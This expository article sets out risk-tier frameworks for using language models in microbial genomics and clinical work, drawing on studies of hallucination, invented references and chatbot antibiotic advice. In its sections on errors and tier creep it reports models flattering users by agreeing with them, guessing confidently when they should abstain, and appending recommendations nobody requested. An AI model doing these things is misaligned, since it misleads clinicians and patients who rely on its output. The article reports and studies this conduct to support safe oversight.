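# Graduated safeguards for language models in high-stakes specialist work

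## What specialists use language models for, and how the outputs go wrong

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that write text in reply to a typed request. Doctors, laboratory scientists and other specialists use them for tasks ranging from correcting grammar to reading test results, and a mistake is far more harmful in some of these tasks than in others. Under graduated safeguards, an institution therefore sorts tasks into risk tiers by how much harm a mistake could do, and sets the minimum checks or restrictions that apply in each tier before anyone uses the output.

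Microbial genomics, the study of bacteria and other microbes through their DNA, makes a good example because tasks of every level turn up there around a single document. Suppose a hospital laboratory has sequenced a bacterium from a patient's urine. Its software produces a report with the species, a long list of genes, and a note that one of the genes has links to antibiotic resistance. A microbiologist opens a chatbot and makes five requests in the course of a day:

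- explain what a plasmid is (a small loop of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another);
- tidy up a paragraph on how the laboratory did the sequencing;
- write a script that pulls the resistance genes out of two hundred similar reports;
- interpret this resistance gene for this patient;
- advise whether three similar infections on one ward are an outbreak, and what to do about it.

A language model writes in the same clear, confident, well-organised prose for every task, but the harm its errors can do varies widely. A wrong definition of "plasmid" does little harm and is easy to check in any textbook. An author who knows what she meant will probably notice an edit that turns "may" into "does". Running a script is only a partial check, because a script that skips one gene in twenty can finish without an error message and spoil the whole batch. When the question is about a resistance gene,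 a wrong answer looks the same on the screen as a right one, and a doctor may choose a drug based on it. Wrong advice about an outbreak could close a ward unnecessarily or let an infection spread, and weeks may pass before anyone knows which. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks tasks much like these from low to very high risk.

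Most everyday use is probably near the top of that list. *Role of large language models in mental health research*, an international survey, found that 69% of the 496 researchers who used the models did so to proofread or clarify writing, about half to write or refine statistical code, and 38% to summarise or organise literature. These researchers work on mental health, so the exact shares may differ for microbiologists.

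### Resistance genes, alleles and susceptibility tests

The fourth request involves antimicrobial resistance (AMR), which is a microbe's ability to survive a drug meant to kill it or stop its growth. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making something in the cell, usually a protein. The product of a resistance gene can help a microbe survive such a drug. For example, some resistance genes carry the instructions for an enzyme that breaks penicillin apart.

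Genes come in versions, called alleles, that differ by a few letters of DNA. One allele may code for an enzyme that destroys only the older penicillins, while a closely related allele codes for one that also destroys the drugs doctors try next. Early software for finding resistance genes often could not tell alleles apart, which *Predicting antibiotic resistance genes and bacterial phenotypes based on protein language models* lists among the software's main weaknesses.

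Even the right allele does not prove that a bacterium is resistant. Biologists separate an organism's genotype, what its DNA contains, from its phenotype, what it does. A bacterium may carry a resistance gene that is broken or barely switched on. *Uncovering species- and drug-class-specific antimicrobial resistance mechanisms* (Cheon, Nguyen and Unno, 2026) describes a systematic mismatch between the resistance that software predicts from genomes and the resistance observed in laboratories. One reason is that gene catalogues ignore expression, meaning how actively the cell uses a gene.

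To find the phenotype, a laboratory runs a susceptibility test. In the common disk method, a technician spreads the bacteria on a plate, lays small disks of antibiotic on top and lets the bacteria grow. A drug that works leaves a clear ring around its disk. The technician measures the ring, compares it with a published threshold and reports the bacterium as susceptible, intermediate or resistant. Results typically take 24 to 72 hours, according to Sprockel Díaz, Sotomonte and Buitrago (2026), in *A custom GPT-based model for the automated analysis and interpretation*. Software can search a finished genome for resistance genes in minutes, so a doctor with a sick patient has a reason to use the genome instead of waiting for the plate.

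### Why fluent text can be false

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In the second stage, people rate its answers, and further training shifts it towards the kind they rate highly. The model answers a question by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains that a model on its own looks nothing up as it does this. The same process produces both true sentences and invented ones, usually called hallucinations, and the two are equally polished.

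Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, think that this "autocomplete" account misses the underlying cause. (Three of the four work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.) They start with a task easier than writing, which is judging whether a finished statement is valid. Any language model can be used for this, at least roughly, by treating statements it gives a high probability as valid and the others as invalid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate when classifying a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The bound has two correction terms, which stay small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. So where nothing in the training text helps distinguish true statements from false ones, a model that answers anyway will produce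 falsehoods, even if every sentence it learned from was correct.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its standard example because no pattern links a person to a date. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts. When asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

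Every human gene has a catalogue number in Ensembl, a public genome database, and nobody could work out the number from the gene's name. For *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, Forero (2026) gave six free chatbots lists of gene names in January 2025 and asked for the numbers. On average, 5% of the answers were right. Some of the rest belonged to other genes, and some did not exist. All six chatbots did write a working script for drawing a chart of gene activity. The models were often small and are now well out of date, so the 5% is a poor guide to current products. The contrast between the two tasks is still instructive, because code, unlike catalogue numbers, follows rules that a model can learn.

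Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of answering "I don't know" because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Human ratings also encourage guessing because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes. If this explanation is right, better scoring would reduce hallucination. Sharpton and colleagues, however, regard hallucination as inherent in the way models generate text. Under either explanation, readers today cannot judge whether an answer is true from its tone.

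### Four kinds of system

Ang and colleagues distinguish four partly overlapping types of program that are called "language models." Their paper is a narrative review with no measurements of its own, so evidence on how well each type performs has to come from other sources.

General-purpose models, the ordinary chatbots, typically fail by giving a fluent but unfounded explanation, or by applying a correct general idea wrongly to a particular genome. They have improved a good deal. In *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning*, Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) gave several of them 104 exercises from Rosalind, a teaching site for bioinformatics. GPT-5.2 solved 77%, compared with 47% for the older GPT-4o on a university's chat platform. But GPT-5.2 solved only 57% of the exercises on lining up and comparing sequences.

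A second group of models is adapted to biomedical text. *Ten simple rules for optimal and careful use of generative AI* gives BioBERT, PubMedBERT and BioGPT as examples. These models handle biomedical vocabulary better, but they still invent references and overstate findings, and their fluency in the field's language can make those mistakes harder to spot. Skill with medical language also does not transfer automatically to work on antimicrobial resistance. *Computational paradigms for antimicrobial resistance prediction* calls that step "not plug-and-play".

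Models trained on biological sequences process the letters of DNA or proteins instead of sentences. Such a model may take a protein's sequence and return a score for how likely the protein is to confer drug resistance. The usual problem is interpreting the score, because a figure such as 0.87 comes with no information about the organism, the drug or the laboratory evidence.

Hybrids connect a language model to an outside tool, such as a search engine, a database, or a program that runs code. A retrieval-augmented system is a hybrid that answers using documents or database entries supplied to it. It can quote a real source but apply it to the wrong species, or rely on an old release of a database. Sharpton and colleagues say that tools shift the work of checking elsewhere without removing it, and the experiments mostly support this. When Rajesh and colleagues gave two models a bioinformatics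 textbook, overall scores fell slightly, from 50% to 46% for GPT-4o and from 55% to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. (One sentence in the paper gives Claude's score without the book as 77%, but the paper's count of 57 correct out of 104 is 55%.) A textbook may be the wrong aid for computational puzzles.

Well-chosen documents help more. Giske, Bressan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4-based AI agents*, uploaded the European guidelines on susceptibility testing to a custom version of GPT-4 and showed it photographs and measurements of disk tests. Without the guidelines, GPT-4 gave a usable reading in only a fifth of cases. With them, it caught 95.4% of the bacteria that make extended-spectrum beta-lactamases (ESBLs), enzymes that defeat many common antibiotics, while human experts caught 98.0%. It also raised many false alarms, correctly clearing only 69.2% of the bacteria without these enzymes,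 compared with 99.1% for the experts.

That was a 2023 model. Sprockel Díaz and colleagues gave GPT-5, with retrieval, 210 susceptibility reports from a hospital in Bogotá. It identified the correct resistance mechanism in 95.7% of them, with hardly any false alarms for ESBLs. Some of the gain surely comes from the newer model, but GPT-5's task was also easier because the results were already sorted into susceptible, intermediate and resistant, and it did not have to read a plate. Its answers were also checked against the judgement of only one specialist.

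### Four groups of error, and two habits

Ang and colleagues sort the failures into four groups. The most obvious is factual and citation error, which includes invented genes, mechanisms, tools and references. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for 300 references on the intensive care of brain injury and disease, with web search switched off and an instruction not to fabricate. Of these, 55% contained some inaccuracy and 28.3% did not exist. The share of invented references ranged from 8% for DeepSeek to 50% for Grok. A missing identifying number was a weak warning sign, as 54% of the invented references lacked one, compared with 26% of the others. Three of the invented references had a number that led to a real publication.

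A Columbia University team audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 277 papers from early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Language models are the obvious suspected cause, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) also mentions paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

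Overinterpretation is subtler because every fact in the output may be real, but the conclusion is stronger than the data support, as when "carries a resistance gene" becomes "is resistant". Models also overstate findings when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in human ones, and asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem. The models date from early 2025 or before.

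Outputs can also lose their provenance, the record of which data, tool, model and database version produced a statement. Alshehri (2026), in *Interpreting antimicrobial resistance from bacterial whole-genome sequencing*, notes that different tools can report different resistance genes for the same bacterium. If a chatbot's summary reads "three resistance genes detected" and omits the tool and the database release, a colleague who finds four cannot tell whether anybody made a mistake. Losing provenance does harm even when the summary is accurate, a point that *Scientific slop* makes about genomic knowledge in general.

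In the remaining group, people use an output as decision support without qualified review. The output might be right, but nobody competent has checked the grounds for it, so wrong ones get through too. In *Assessing ChatGPT’s theoretical knowledge and prescriptive accuracy in bacterial infections*, GPT-4 chose the wrong antibiotic more often than infectious disease doctors did and tended towards colistin, a less recommended drug. The difference in treatment choices fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). GPT-5 did much better in Bogotá, but Sprockel Díaz and colleagues still counted nine errors in 210 reports. Four would have led to an unnecessarily broad antibiotic and five to a drug that might fail.

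Sharpton and colleagues add two tendencies of the models that can make any of these errors worse. One is sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with the user, which they trace to the second stage of training. A microbiologist who writes "this looks like an outbreak to me, do you agree?" makes the model more likely to confirm what she was already inclined to believe. Sharpton and colleagues offer practical guidance and do not quantify the effect.

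The other habit is overconfidence, or stating an uncertain claim as if it were certain. The disk tests of Giske and colleagues give some idea of how it looks in a laboratory. The custom GPT-4 used a median of 158 words to justify each reading, compared with eight for the human experts, and in some cases it reached the right answer by a wrong argument. Its readings matched across three runs on the same material in 81.9% of cases, while the three experts' readings matched in 94.4%. A user who saw only one run would have had a long justification and no sign that another run might give a different reading.

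## Deciding which risk tier a task belongs to

The same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on what happens to the answer. A microbiologist who asks a chatbot which drugs a resistance gene affects may be preparing a lecture or advising on a patient tonight, and she will probably get much the same text either way. An institution therefore has to classify a task together with the use someone will make of the output. Several groups published schemes for this in 2026, and their criteria combine into five steps:

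1. State the task and the intended use of the output.
2. Name the worst credible error.
3. Ask who could detect the error, and how.
4. Ask whether anyone could reverse its effects.
5. Assign the tier.

"Interpret this resistance gene for a patient" is too vague a task to classify. A usable statement would be "explain what this gene implies about which antibiotics will work, for a doctor who must choose one before the susceptibility test is finished". The worst credible error is then that the model makes a resistant bacterium look treatable with a drug that will fail. An error is credible if models do make errors of its kind, as GPT-5 did in Bogotá. Nothing in the text would alert the doctor. A microbiologist could catch the mistake by looking the gene up in a curated database, whose entries experts select and check. Otherwise the susceptibility test would expose it after one to three days.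 The doctor could then switch drugs, but a patient with a severe infection would have gone without effective treatment for those days. The task belongs in a high tier because the harm is serious and a correction may come too late.

The script that pulls resistance genes out of two hundred reports belongs in a lower tier. Its worst credible error is to skip a gene without warning, which the microbiologist can detect by running the script on a few reports whose genes she has already listed by hand. She can then fix the script and run it again. The lower tier applies only while the results are going into a research table. If the laboratory uses the script to fill in reports for doctors, a skipped gene can affect a patient's treatment, and the script belongs in the same tier as those reports.

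Stating the intended use first is hard when a program will attempt almost anything. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt discuss this problem for companies that provide medical language models in Europe in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*. Risk management there starts from a clear intended use and then works through the risks, which they think suits language models badly. They propose that a company consider different use cases, risks and trade-offs first, and formulate the intended use from them. The Oxford Internet Institute summarises this approach in *LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management*. A laboratory can borrow the idea by rewriting its statement of use once it has named the worst error. If that error comes from a use nobody meant to allow, the statement needs a limit such as "for teaching only". The wording can also have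 legal weight, because models intended to influence clinical decisions fall under medical device rules, as *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out.

The answer to "who could detect the error?" should be a person or a test, even though asking a second chatbot is quicker and cheaper. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 healthcare studies in which one model graded another's output. Li and colleagues argue that models from the same family share the same gaps in knowledge, so the grader will pass mistakes it would have made itself. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human expert. Their MedJUDGE framework, which covers validity, safety and accountability, includes three clinical risk tiers for the grading systems themselves. On this view, using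 a chatbot as a checker also needs a tier. Sharpton and colleagues see some value in asking a model from a different company. If the two models disagree, the user knows which claims to look up, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

### A scheme for microbial genomics

Ang and colleagues give the most detailed scheme for work on microbes. For each of nine kinds of task, they state the risk level, what the model may do, and what safeguard the user must apply.

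| Task | Risk level | What the model may do | Required safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational explanation | Low | Explain concepts and support teaching | Check against textbooks, software documentation, curated databases or expert notes |
| Language editing of manuscripts | Low to moderate | Edit, restructure and improve readability | The author reviews the text and checks the citation behind each claim |
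| Literature synthesis | Moderate | Organise studies by theme and draft a preliminary synthesis | Verify the primary papers and their identifying numbers; audit the citations |
| Code generation | Moderate | Draft, debug and document scripts | Run tests, keep versions, record dependencies and review the workflow |
| Genome annotation (labelling genes with their likely functions) | Moderate | Give a preliminary explanation and draft a report | Check curated databases, the sequence evidence, the organism and the quality of the genome |
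| Microbiome and metagenomics (studying whole microbial communities through their DNA) | Moderate to high | Summarise and draft a cautious interpretation | Check the statistical model, sample records, database version and study design, and allow for data that give only proportions |
| AMR interpretation | High | Explain cautiously, after validated software has produced a result | Verify in an AMR database, consider the organism, use susceptibility data where available, and obtain expert review |
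| Virulence and pathogenicity (a microbe's capacity to cause disease) | High | Explain the context only | Make no claim of pathogenicity without experimental, genomic or epidemiological evidence |
| Clinical or public health inference | Very high | Nothing that serves as independent decision support | Obtain review by qualified clinical, laboratory, microbiology or public health staff |

For tasks in the last row, no one may act on the model's recommendation until a qualified person has reviewed it, but the model may still draft material for a specialist to examine.

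Ang and colleagues based the levels on six criteria:

- the potential consequence of an incorrect output;
- how much biological inference the task requires;
- how far the answer depends on a current database with a known origin;
- how reproducible the result has to be;
- the need for expert review;
- the likelihood of overinterpretation or hallucination.

A task's risk tier depends on how easily its result can be distorted, as well as on the consequences of a mistake. A mistaken account of someone's gut bacteria will usually do less immediate harm than a mistaken account of a resistance gene. But the microbiome task is still rated moderate to high in the table because many things can distort the result, including the study design, differences between batches of samples, the database release and the temptation to call a correlation a cause.

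Ang and colleagues give no weights for the six criteria and no rule for combining them, so a laboratory cannot work out the tier of a tenth task and has to argue by analogy with the nine listed tasks. The criterion of needing expert review is also partly circular, since the main reason to assign a tier is to find out whether a task needs expert review. A laboratory would do better to ask a question about the task itself, namely whether anyone but an expert could spot the error.

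### Schemes built on other criteria

Ang and colleagues rate kinds of task. Sharpton and colleagues rate a particular output in the hands of a particular person, using three criteria. Verifiability is whether anyone can check the output independently, as one can run a script or look up a reference. Expertise is whether the user would recognise an error. Consequence is what happens if the output is wrong. From these they derive three levels of checking:

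- light, meaning spot checks, for low-stakes output within the user's expertise;
- thorough, meaning a systematic check, for anything high-stakes or intended for publication;
- external, meaning validation by someone or something else, for any output outside the user's expertise, however reasonable it looks.

A lack of expertise alone can move an output to the top level. Sharpton and colleagues expect this to happen often in highly specialised fields, because models are trained on less text about them and make more mistakes, and fewer people are qualified to spot the errors.

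Doctors in intensive care worry instead that they may have no time to correct a mistake. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) assigns tiers by how much the patient could be harmed, how easily the decision can be reversed and how much independent clinical judgement is needed to act on the output safely. Tier 1 covers low-risk work whose errors are easy to find and undo, such as teaching materials and handover notes. Tier 2 covers output that informs a clinician's thinking without determining treatment, such as a summary of guidelines or of a complicated case before a ward round. Tier 3 includes drug doses, ventilator settings, triage and end-of-life decisions. The framework would exclude language models from Tier 3 tasks except in formally governed research or pilot projects.

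Devanand and colleagues turn the criteria into three questions for the bedside, but the answers can conflict. A "yes" to "could an error directly harm the patient?" points to Tier 2 or 3, while a "yes" to "is the decision reversible if wrong?" points to Tier 1. For a poor choice of antibiotic, the answer to both is yes. A separate rule in their scheme settles this case by placing any output that informs a decision about a patient's management in at least Tier 2. It would also help to ask how soon the decision could be reversed in practice, since a doctor can change an antibiotic at any time but learns of the need only when the test result arrives.

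*Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice* (Mohammad et al., 2026) proposes four risk tiers for medicine as a whole. The low tier includes patient education, appointment scheduling and public health material that a human will review. The moderate tier covers tools that inform clinical work, such as those that summarize medical records or warn about drug interactions. The high tier covers tools that directly influence important decisions, such as those that recommend treatments for individual patients. The critical tier includes autonomous diagnosis and prescribing, and the paper strongly discourages their routine use.

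The two clinical schemes differ most on the discharge summary, the document that tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. Devanand and colleagues put it in Tier 1 because the model only writes a draft and a clinician reviews it, while Mohammad and co-authors put it in their high tier. Classifications of case summaries also differ. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of models in the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment, treats summarising a case as a low-risk administrative task, but Devanand and colleagues put case summaries for ward rounds in Tier 2.

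The higher rating for discharge summaries seems better justified. The worst credible error is a missing or wrong medicine. A doctor who treated the patient could notice it by comparing the draft with the record, but nothing in the draft itself shows that a medicine is missing, and she may have many summaries to sign that afternoon. The family doctor who receives the summary is even less likely to notice. Devanand and colleagues define Tier 1 by errors that are easy to detect and reverse, and a missing medicine may well be hard to detect and hard to reverse.

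### Five tasks under three schemes

Ratings of the same tasks by Ang, Sharpton and Mohammad and their respective co-authors show how much a task's tier depends on the criteria. Sharpton and colleagues have no separate entry for resistance genes or public messages, and Mohammad and colleagues have none for resistance genes or research literature, so the table's ratings for these are inferences from each paper's criteria or nearest examples.

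| Task | Ang and colleagues | Sharpton and colleagues | Mohammad and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a plasmid is | Low | Light check if the reader knows the field, external if not | Low |
| Summarise published studies of a resistance gene | Moderate | Thorough check; literature synthesis is among the riskiest uses | Moderate, by analogy with guideline summaries |
| Write a script to extract resistance genes | Moderate | Thorough check if the results are for publication, but code has the most favourable risk profile | No matching example |
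| Interpret a resistance gene for a patient | High | Thorough check for a specialist, external for anyone else | Moderate if it supports a clinician's reasoning, high if it recommends treatment |
| Draft a public health message | Very high if it suggests outbreak risk or a response | Thorough check for a specialist, external for anyone else | Low if a human reviews the draft |

The disagreement over the plasmid question comes from who the reader is. Someone new to genetics cannot tell a good explanation from a confident bad one, so Sharpton and colleagues would want an outside check. Any textbook can provide that check for such a common term, so the practical difference is small. It becomes larger when the person asking is a patient. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, a study of chatbot answers to questions about blood vessel disease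 and surgery, warns that general education needs to be clearly separated from individual medical advice. "What is a plasmid?" is a request for education, while "My report mentions a plasmid, should I worry?" is a request for advice, even though the two answers may share most of their sentences.

Sharpton and colleagues rate literature summaries as riskier than the others do because they give great weight to invented references. Devanand and colleagues, who give most weight to harm at the bedside, place literature synthesis in their lowest tier. Both positions make sense because the errors are frequent but usually far from any patient. That distance can be misleading, though, since a false claim in a review can end up in a guideline. The rating also depends on how the writer sets up the task. Sharpton and colleagues advise telling the model not to produce any citations and taking them from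 a reference manager instead, which removes the most direct source of fabricated references.

Ang and colleagues give the script the same level as the literature summary, but Sharpton and colleagues separate them because code can be tested directly. Code has this advantage only if someone tests it, so a microbiologist who pastes in the script and runs it without checking it does not benefit.

For the resistance gene, Mohammad and co-authors would consider whether the output is information for the doctor to weigh or an instruction on what to prescribe. Ang and colleagues rate the interpretation as high-risk before any doctor is involved. They have a good reason, since overinterpretation happens in the step from genotype to phenotype, and a doctor who receives "this bacterium is resistant" as background information will prescribe accordingly.

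The ratings for public health messages range from low to very high, which is the widest gap and the easiest to misread. Part of the gap arises because the papers consider different tasks. Mohammad and co-authors give the example of a vaccine awareness campaign that experts approve before release. It repeats advice that health authorities have already settled, and the model only supplies the wording. Ang and colleagues are thinking of a model that infers from sequence data that an outbreak is under way or that a hospital should act. A notice reading "three linked infections on Ward 6, visitors should stay away" involves both wording and inference. The wording might be low risk, but the claim that the infections are linked is very high risk, and someone has to establish it before anyone drafts the notice.

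The rest of the gap arises because Mohammad and co-authors rate the task on the assumption that a human will review the draft, and they require human sign-off before anything goes out. Their low rating therefore describes the risk that remains after review. If a press office sees the low rating for public health messaging and concludes that review is optional, the rating no longer holds. It is safer to assign the tier as if no one will review the draft, and then use the tier to decide what review the task needs.

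### Sensitive data

All these steps concern what happens if the output is wrong. What the user types in can also cause harm, even when the answer is perfect. For example, tidying up a paragraph is normally a low-risk task, but the risk is higher if the paragraph contains a patient's name, ward and diagnosis.

Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, sorts inputs into three groups. "Protect" covers raw sequences and clinical, personal, confidential or proprietary data, which nobody should enter into a public or third-party model unless institutional policy and data protection rules explicitly authorise it. "Obtain permissions" covers drafts, unpublished results, code and ideas, where collaborators or the institution must agree first. "Use responsibly" covers requests that reveal nothing private, such as asking what a term means or which software package to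 use. Auslander advises treating every input as something the service might keep and share.

Projects on bacterial DNA can pose a privacy risk to patients, even though the DNA isn't human. Ang and colleagues point out that microbial projects may carry details of location, outbreak, host or health even with the names removed. A colleague may be able to identify the patients from the dates of three infections on one small ward.

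Whether a task exposes protected data should be decided separately from its risk tier, because either can change without the other. If the microbiologist who wants the script pastes in two hundred patient reports to show the model their format, she exposes protected data. If she pastes in one made-up report with the same layout, she gets the same script, with the same risk of a skipped gene, and reveals nothing. A hospital that installs its own secure model has solved much of the data problem, but the model's advice on an outbreak is no safer to follow than before. Mohammad and co-authors blur the distinction by listing research on patient datasets in the critical tier beside autonomous prescribing. Both may deserve strict control, but they call for different safeguards: data protection to prevent leaks, and a doctor's review of the output to catch wrong prescriptions.

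### Mixed requests, drift and missing expertise

A single request often covers several tiers. A microbiologist might ask a model to summarise a genome report in plain language for the ward and say whether the ward should change the antibiotic. The summary belongs to the moderate or high tier, and the treatment advice belongs to the very high tier. She can let the model write the summary and take the treatment question to a specialist. If she cannot separate the parts, the whole output should take the highest tier of any part, because readers on the ward will not know which checks each sentence had.

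Splitting a task into parts with different tiers is less safe when one part supplies material for another, because a mistake in the lower-tier part carries into the higher-tier one. A summary that drops the word "partial" from "partial match to a resistance gene" will mislead a specialist who reads only the summary. Anything that feeds a high-tier decision therefore needs the same checks as that decision, unless the specialist also sees the original report.

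A conversation can also move up a tier without anyone noticing, which Devanand and colleagues call tier creep. A doctor begins by asking for a tidy version of her notes, then asks what the pattern of results might mean, then what she should do about it. Each request feels like a small step from the last. The model may also raise the tier itself by ending a summary with an unrequested recommendation. Devanand and colleagues suggest that clinicians periodically check whether they are still doing the task they started. They also recommend setting the limit in the prompt, for example by telling the model not to give doses or treatment decisions.

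The move from summary to recommendation matters because a recommendation can require information that a summary does not. Štajduhar (2026), in *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?*, notes that a model can arrange findings from a long hospital record into a coherent history and then suggest diagnoses. But the record may be incomplete because the patient never mentioned a symptom or stopped taking a medicine without telling anyone. A model can summarize such a record accurately and still suggest the wrong diagnosis, even if it made no mistake in reading the text.

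Learning can shift from Tier 1 to Tier 2 in the same way, but over a longer period. Devanand and colleagues put studying for examinations in Tier 1 and learning for use with patients in Tier 2. Their example is a trainee who learns an inaccurate resuscitation procedure from a chatbot and follows it in an emergency. The two kinds of learning are hard to separate because a trainee studying for an examination may be treating patients a month later. Learning emergency procedures probably belongs in Tier 2, even when the trainee says it is for an examination.

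According to Sharpton and colleagues, some signs should prompt an immediate check in any tier: results that fit the user's expectations perfectly, unfamiliar references in the user's own field, precise statistics without a source, and confident recommendations on subjects the user does not know.

Users who lack the expertise for a task are the hardest case for any fixed table of tasks, because the table doesn't account for who the user is. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* notes that patients may not recognise flawed advice and concludes that clinicians should review the advice. Some schemes consider the user when assigning a tier. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of chatbots in mental healthcare, puts general education about mental health in its lowest tier, with minimal supervision,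 but puts any unsupervised use by minors in its highest, alongside crisis intervention.

Among professionals the problem is less visible. A biologist with little training in programming, or a programmer with little training in biology, can now get a working script in a minute. Auslander offers two tests for these users. The first is that for code used in research, they should be able to work out the underlying solution without the model, even if they could not have written it as neatly. The second applies more generally. A user is getting assistance if she can verify that the output carries out a decision she has already made, but she has delegated the work if she cannot judge the output because the model made the decision.

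Auslander's strict rule for code would withhold the tool from many of the people it helps most, since Sharpton and colleagues cite evidence that less experienced developers gain the most from code generation. Auslander does allow them to learn from the model, provided they master the solution before relying on it. Sharpton and colleagues' answer seems more workable for a busy laboratory. The biologist may use the script, but because she lacks expertise, it moves up to external checking and a bioinformatician tests it. This requires users to admit what they don't know, and people who know little about a subject sometimes misjudge how little they know. A laboratory can avoid relying on self-assessment by deciding in advance which roles may check which tasks.

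### Would two people choose the same tier?

Every scheme discussed here reflects the judgement of the people who wrote it. Ang and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual and unvalidated, and ask future studies to report how far independent reviewers agree. Devanand and colleagues settled their tiers through rounds of discussion among the six authors, and call the result a basis for further research. Mohammad and co-authors present theirs in a comment article. A critic can fairly object that if two competent people would put the same task in different tiers, the tier depends more on who assigned it than on the risk.

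No published figures show how often raters agree on tiers, but results from the related task of scoring medical language models' output are not encouraging. Li and colleagues report that in one large evaluation, MedHELM, agreement between clinicians was 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Grading an answer differs from classifying a task, so this figure does not apply directly to tiers. Li and colleagues also found that when models did the grading, they agreed with people more on structured documents (0.82 to 0.93) than on complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71). That gives some reason to think raters would agree more on concrete questions, such as "who could detect this error?", than on "how risky is this?"

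A laboratory can test itself cheaply. Two members of staff classify the same list of tasks separately and compare the results. They should not simply count matches, because two people who call most things low risk will often agree by luck. Suppose each of them sorts 100 tasks into 80 low and 20 high, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Chance alone would give agreement on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

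(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The raters agreed on only ten of the 30 tasks that at least one of them called high risk, although their raw agreement across all tasks was 80%. Disagreement about those 30 tasks could leave a patient without a safeguard.

The objection is weaker at the two ends of the scale. The schemes that cover both ends put basic explanation near the bottom and unsupervised clinical decisions at the top. This agreement is modest evidence, since their authors read much the same literature. The disagreements are mostly in the middle, and many have causes that raters can write down, such as whether a human will review the draft or whether the reader is a specialist. Two raters who first agree on a written statement of the task, its use and its user should therefore disagree less often, although nobody has yet measured by how much.

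If assessments of a task's tier still differ, the higher tier is the sensible default until someone with the relevant expertise decides. However, expert time is scarce, and if a laboratory sends every edited paragraph to a senior microbiologist, she will soon start approving them without reading them.

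## Checking explanations, edits, summaries and code

The senior microbiologist doesn't need to see most everyday requests. The person who asked for an explanation, edit, summary or script can usually check it herself, as long as she compares it with something instead of relying on how well it reads.

### Explanations

A reader can check an explanation of plasmids against a textbook, and an explanation of a software setting against the software's documentation. *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of models that answer public health questions with access to official documents, grades the answers on four criteria. Apart from clarity, which is rarely the problem, these also work as a reader's checklist: whether the answer adds a claim that the source lacks, leaves out a key point, or gets the source's meaning wrong.

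Omissions are common, and they are the easiest of these to miss because readers naturally check the sentences in front of them. In *Healthy LLMs?*, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025) at the UK Health Security Agency tested 24 models on UK government guidance. Their benchmark, PubHealthBench, has 8,090 multiple-choice questions drawn from 687 documents on subjects such as vaccination, food safety and radiation. Each question has one right answer and six wrong ones. For a second test, they removed the options from 760 of the questions and had the models answer in their own words. Another model then judged whether each answer was consistent with the guidance.

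| Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| Phi-4-14B | 87% | 39% |

Every model scored lower on free-text questions than on multiple-choice ones, and o1's 74% was the best free-text score. Multiple-choice options provide cues and let a model reach the answer by elimination, while free text also gives it room to add something false. Some answers contained extra recommendations, but the main faults were omitting or contradicting guidance. o1's worrying answers were often about timing, so a reader checking an explanation of what to do after exposure to an infection should look first at the time limits.

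Part of the gap may come from how answers are marked, because a multiple-choice question tests one fact, while any sentence in a paragraph can make it fail. But chatbot users get paragraphs, so the free-text score is the better guide to what they will read.

On guidance for the general public, o1's free-text answers were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% on clinical guidance. So an explanation for a patient leaflet is more likely to be right than one for a doctor, but the patient is less able to spot a mistake.

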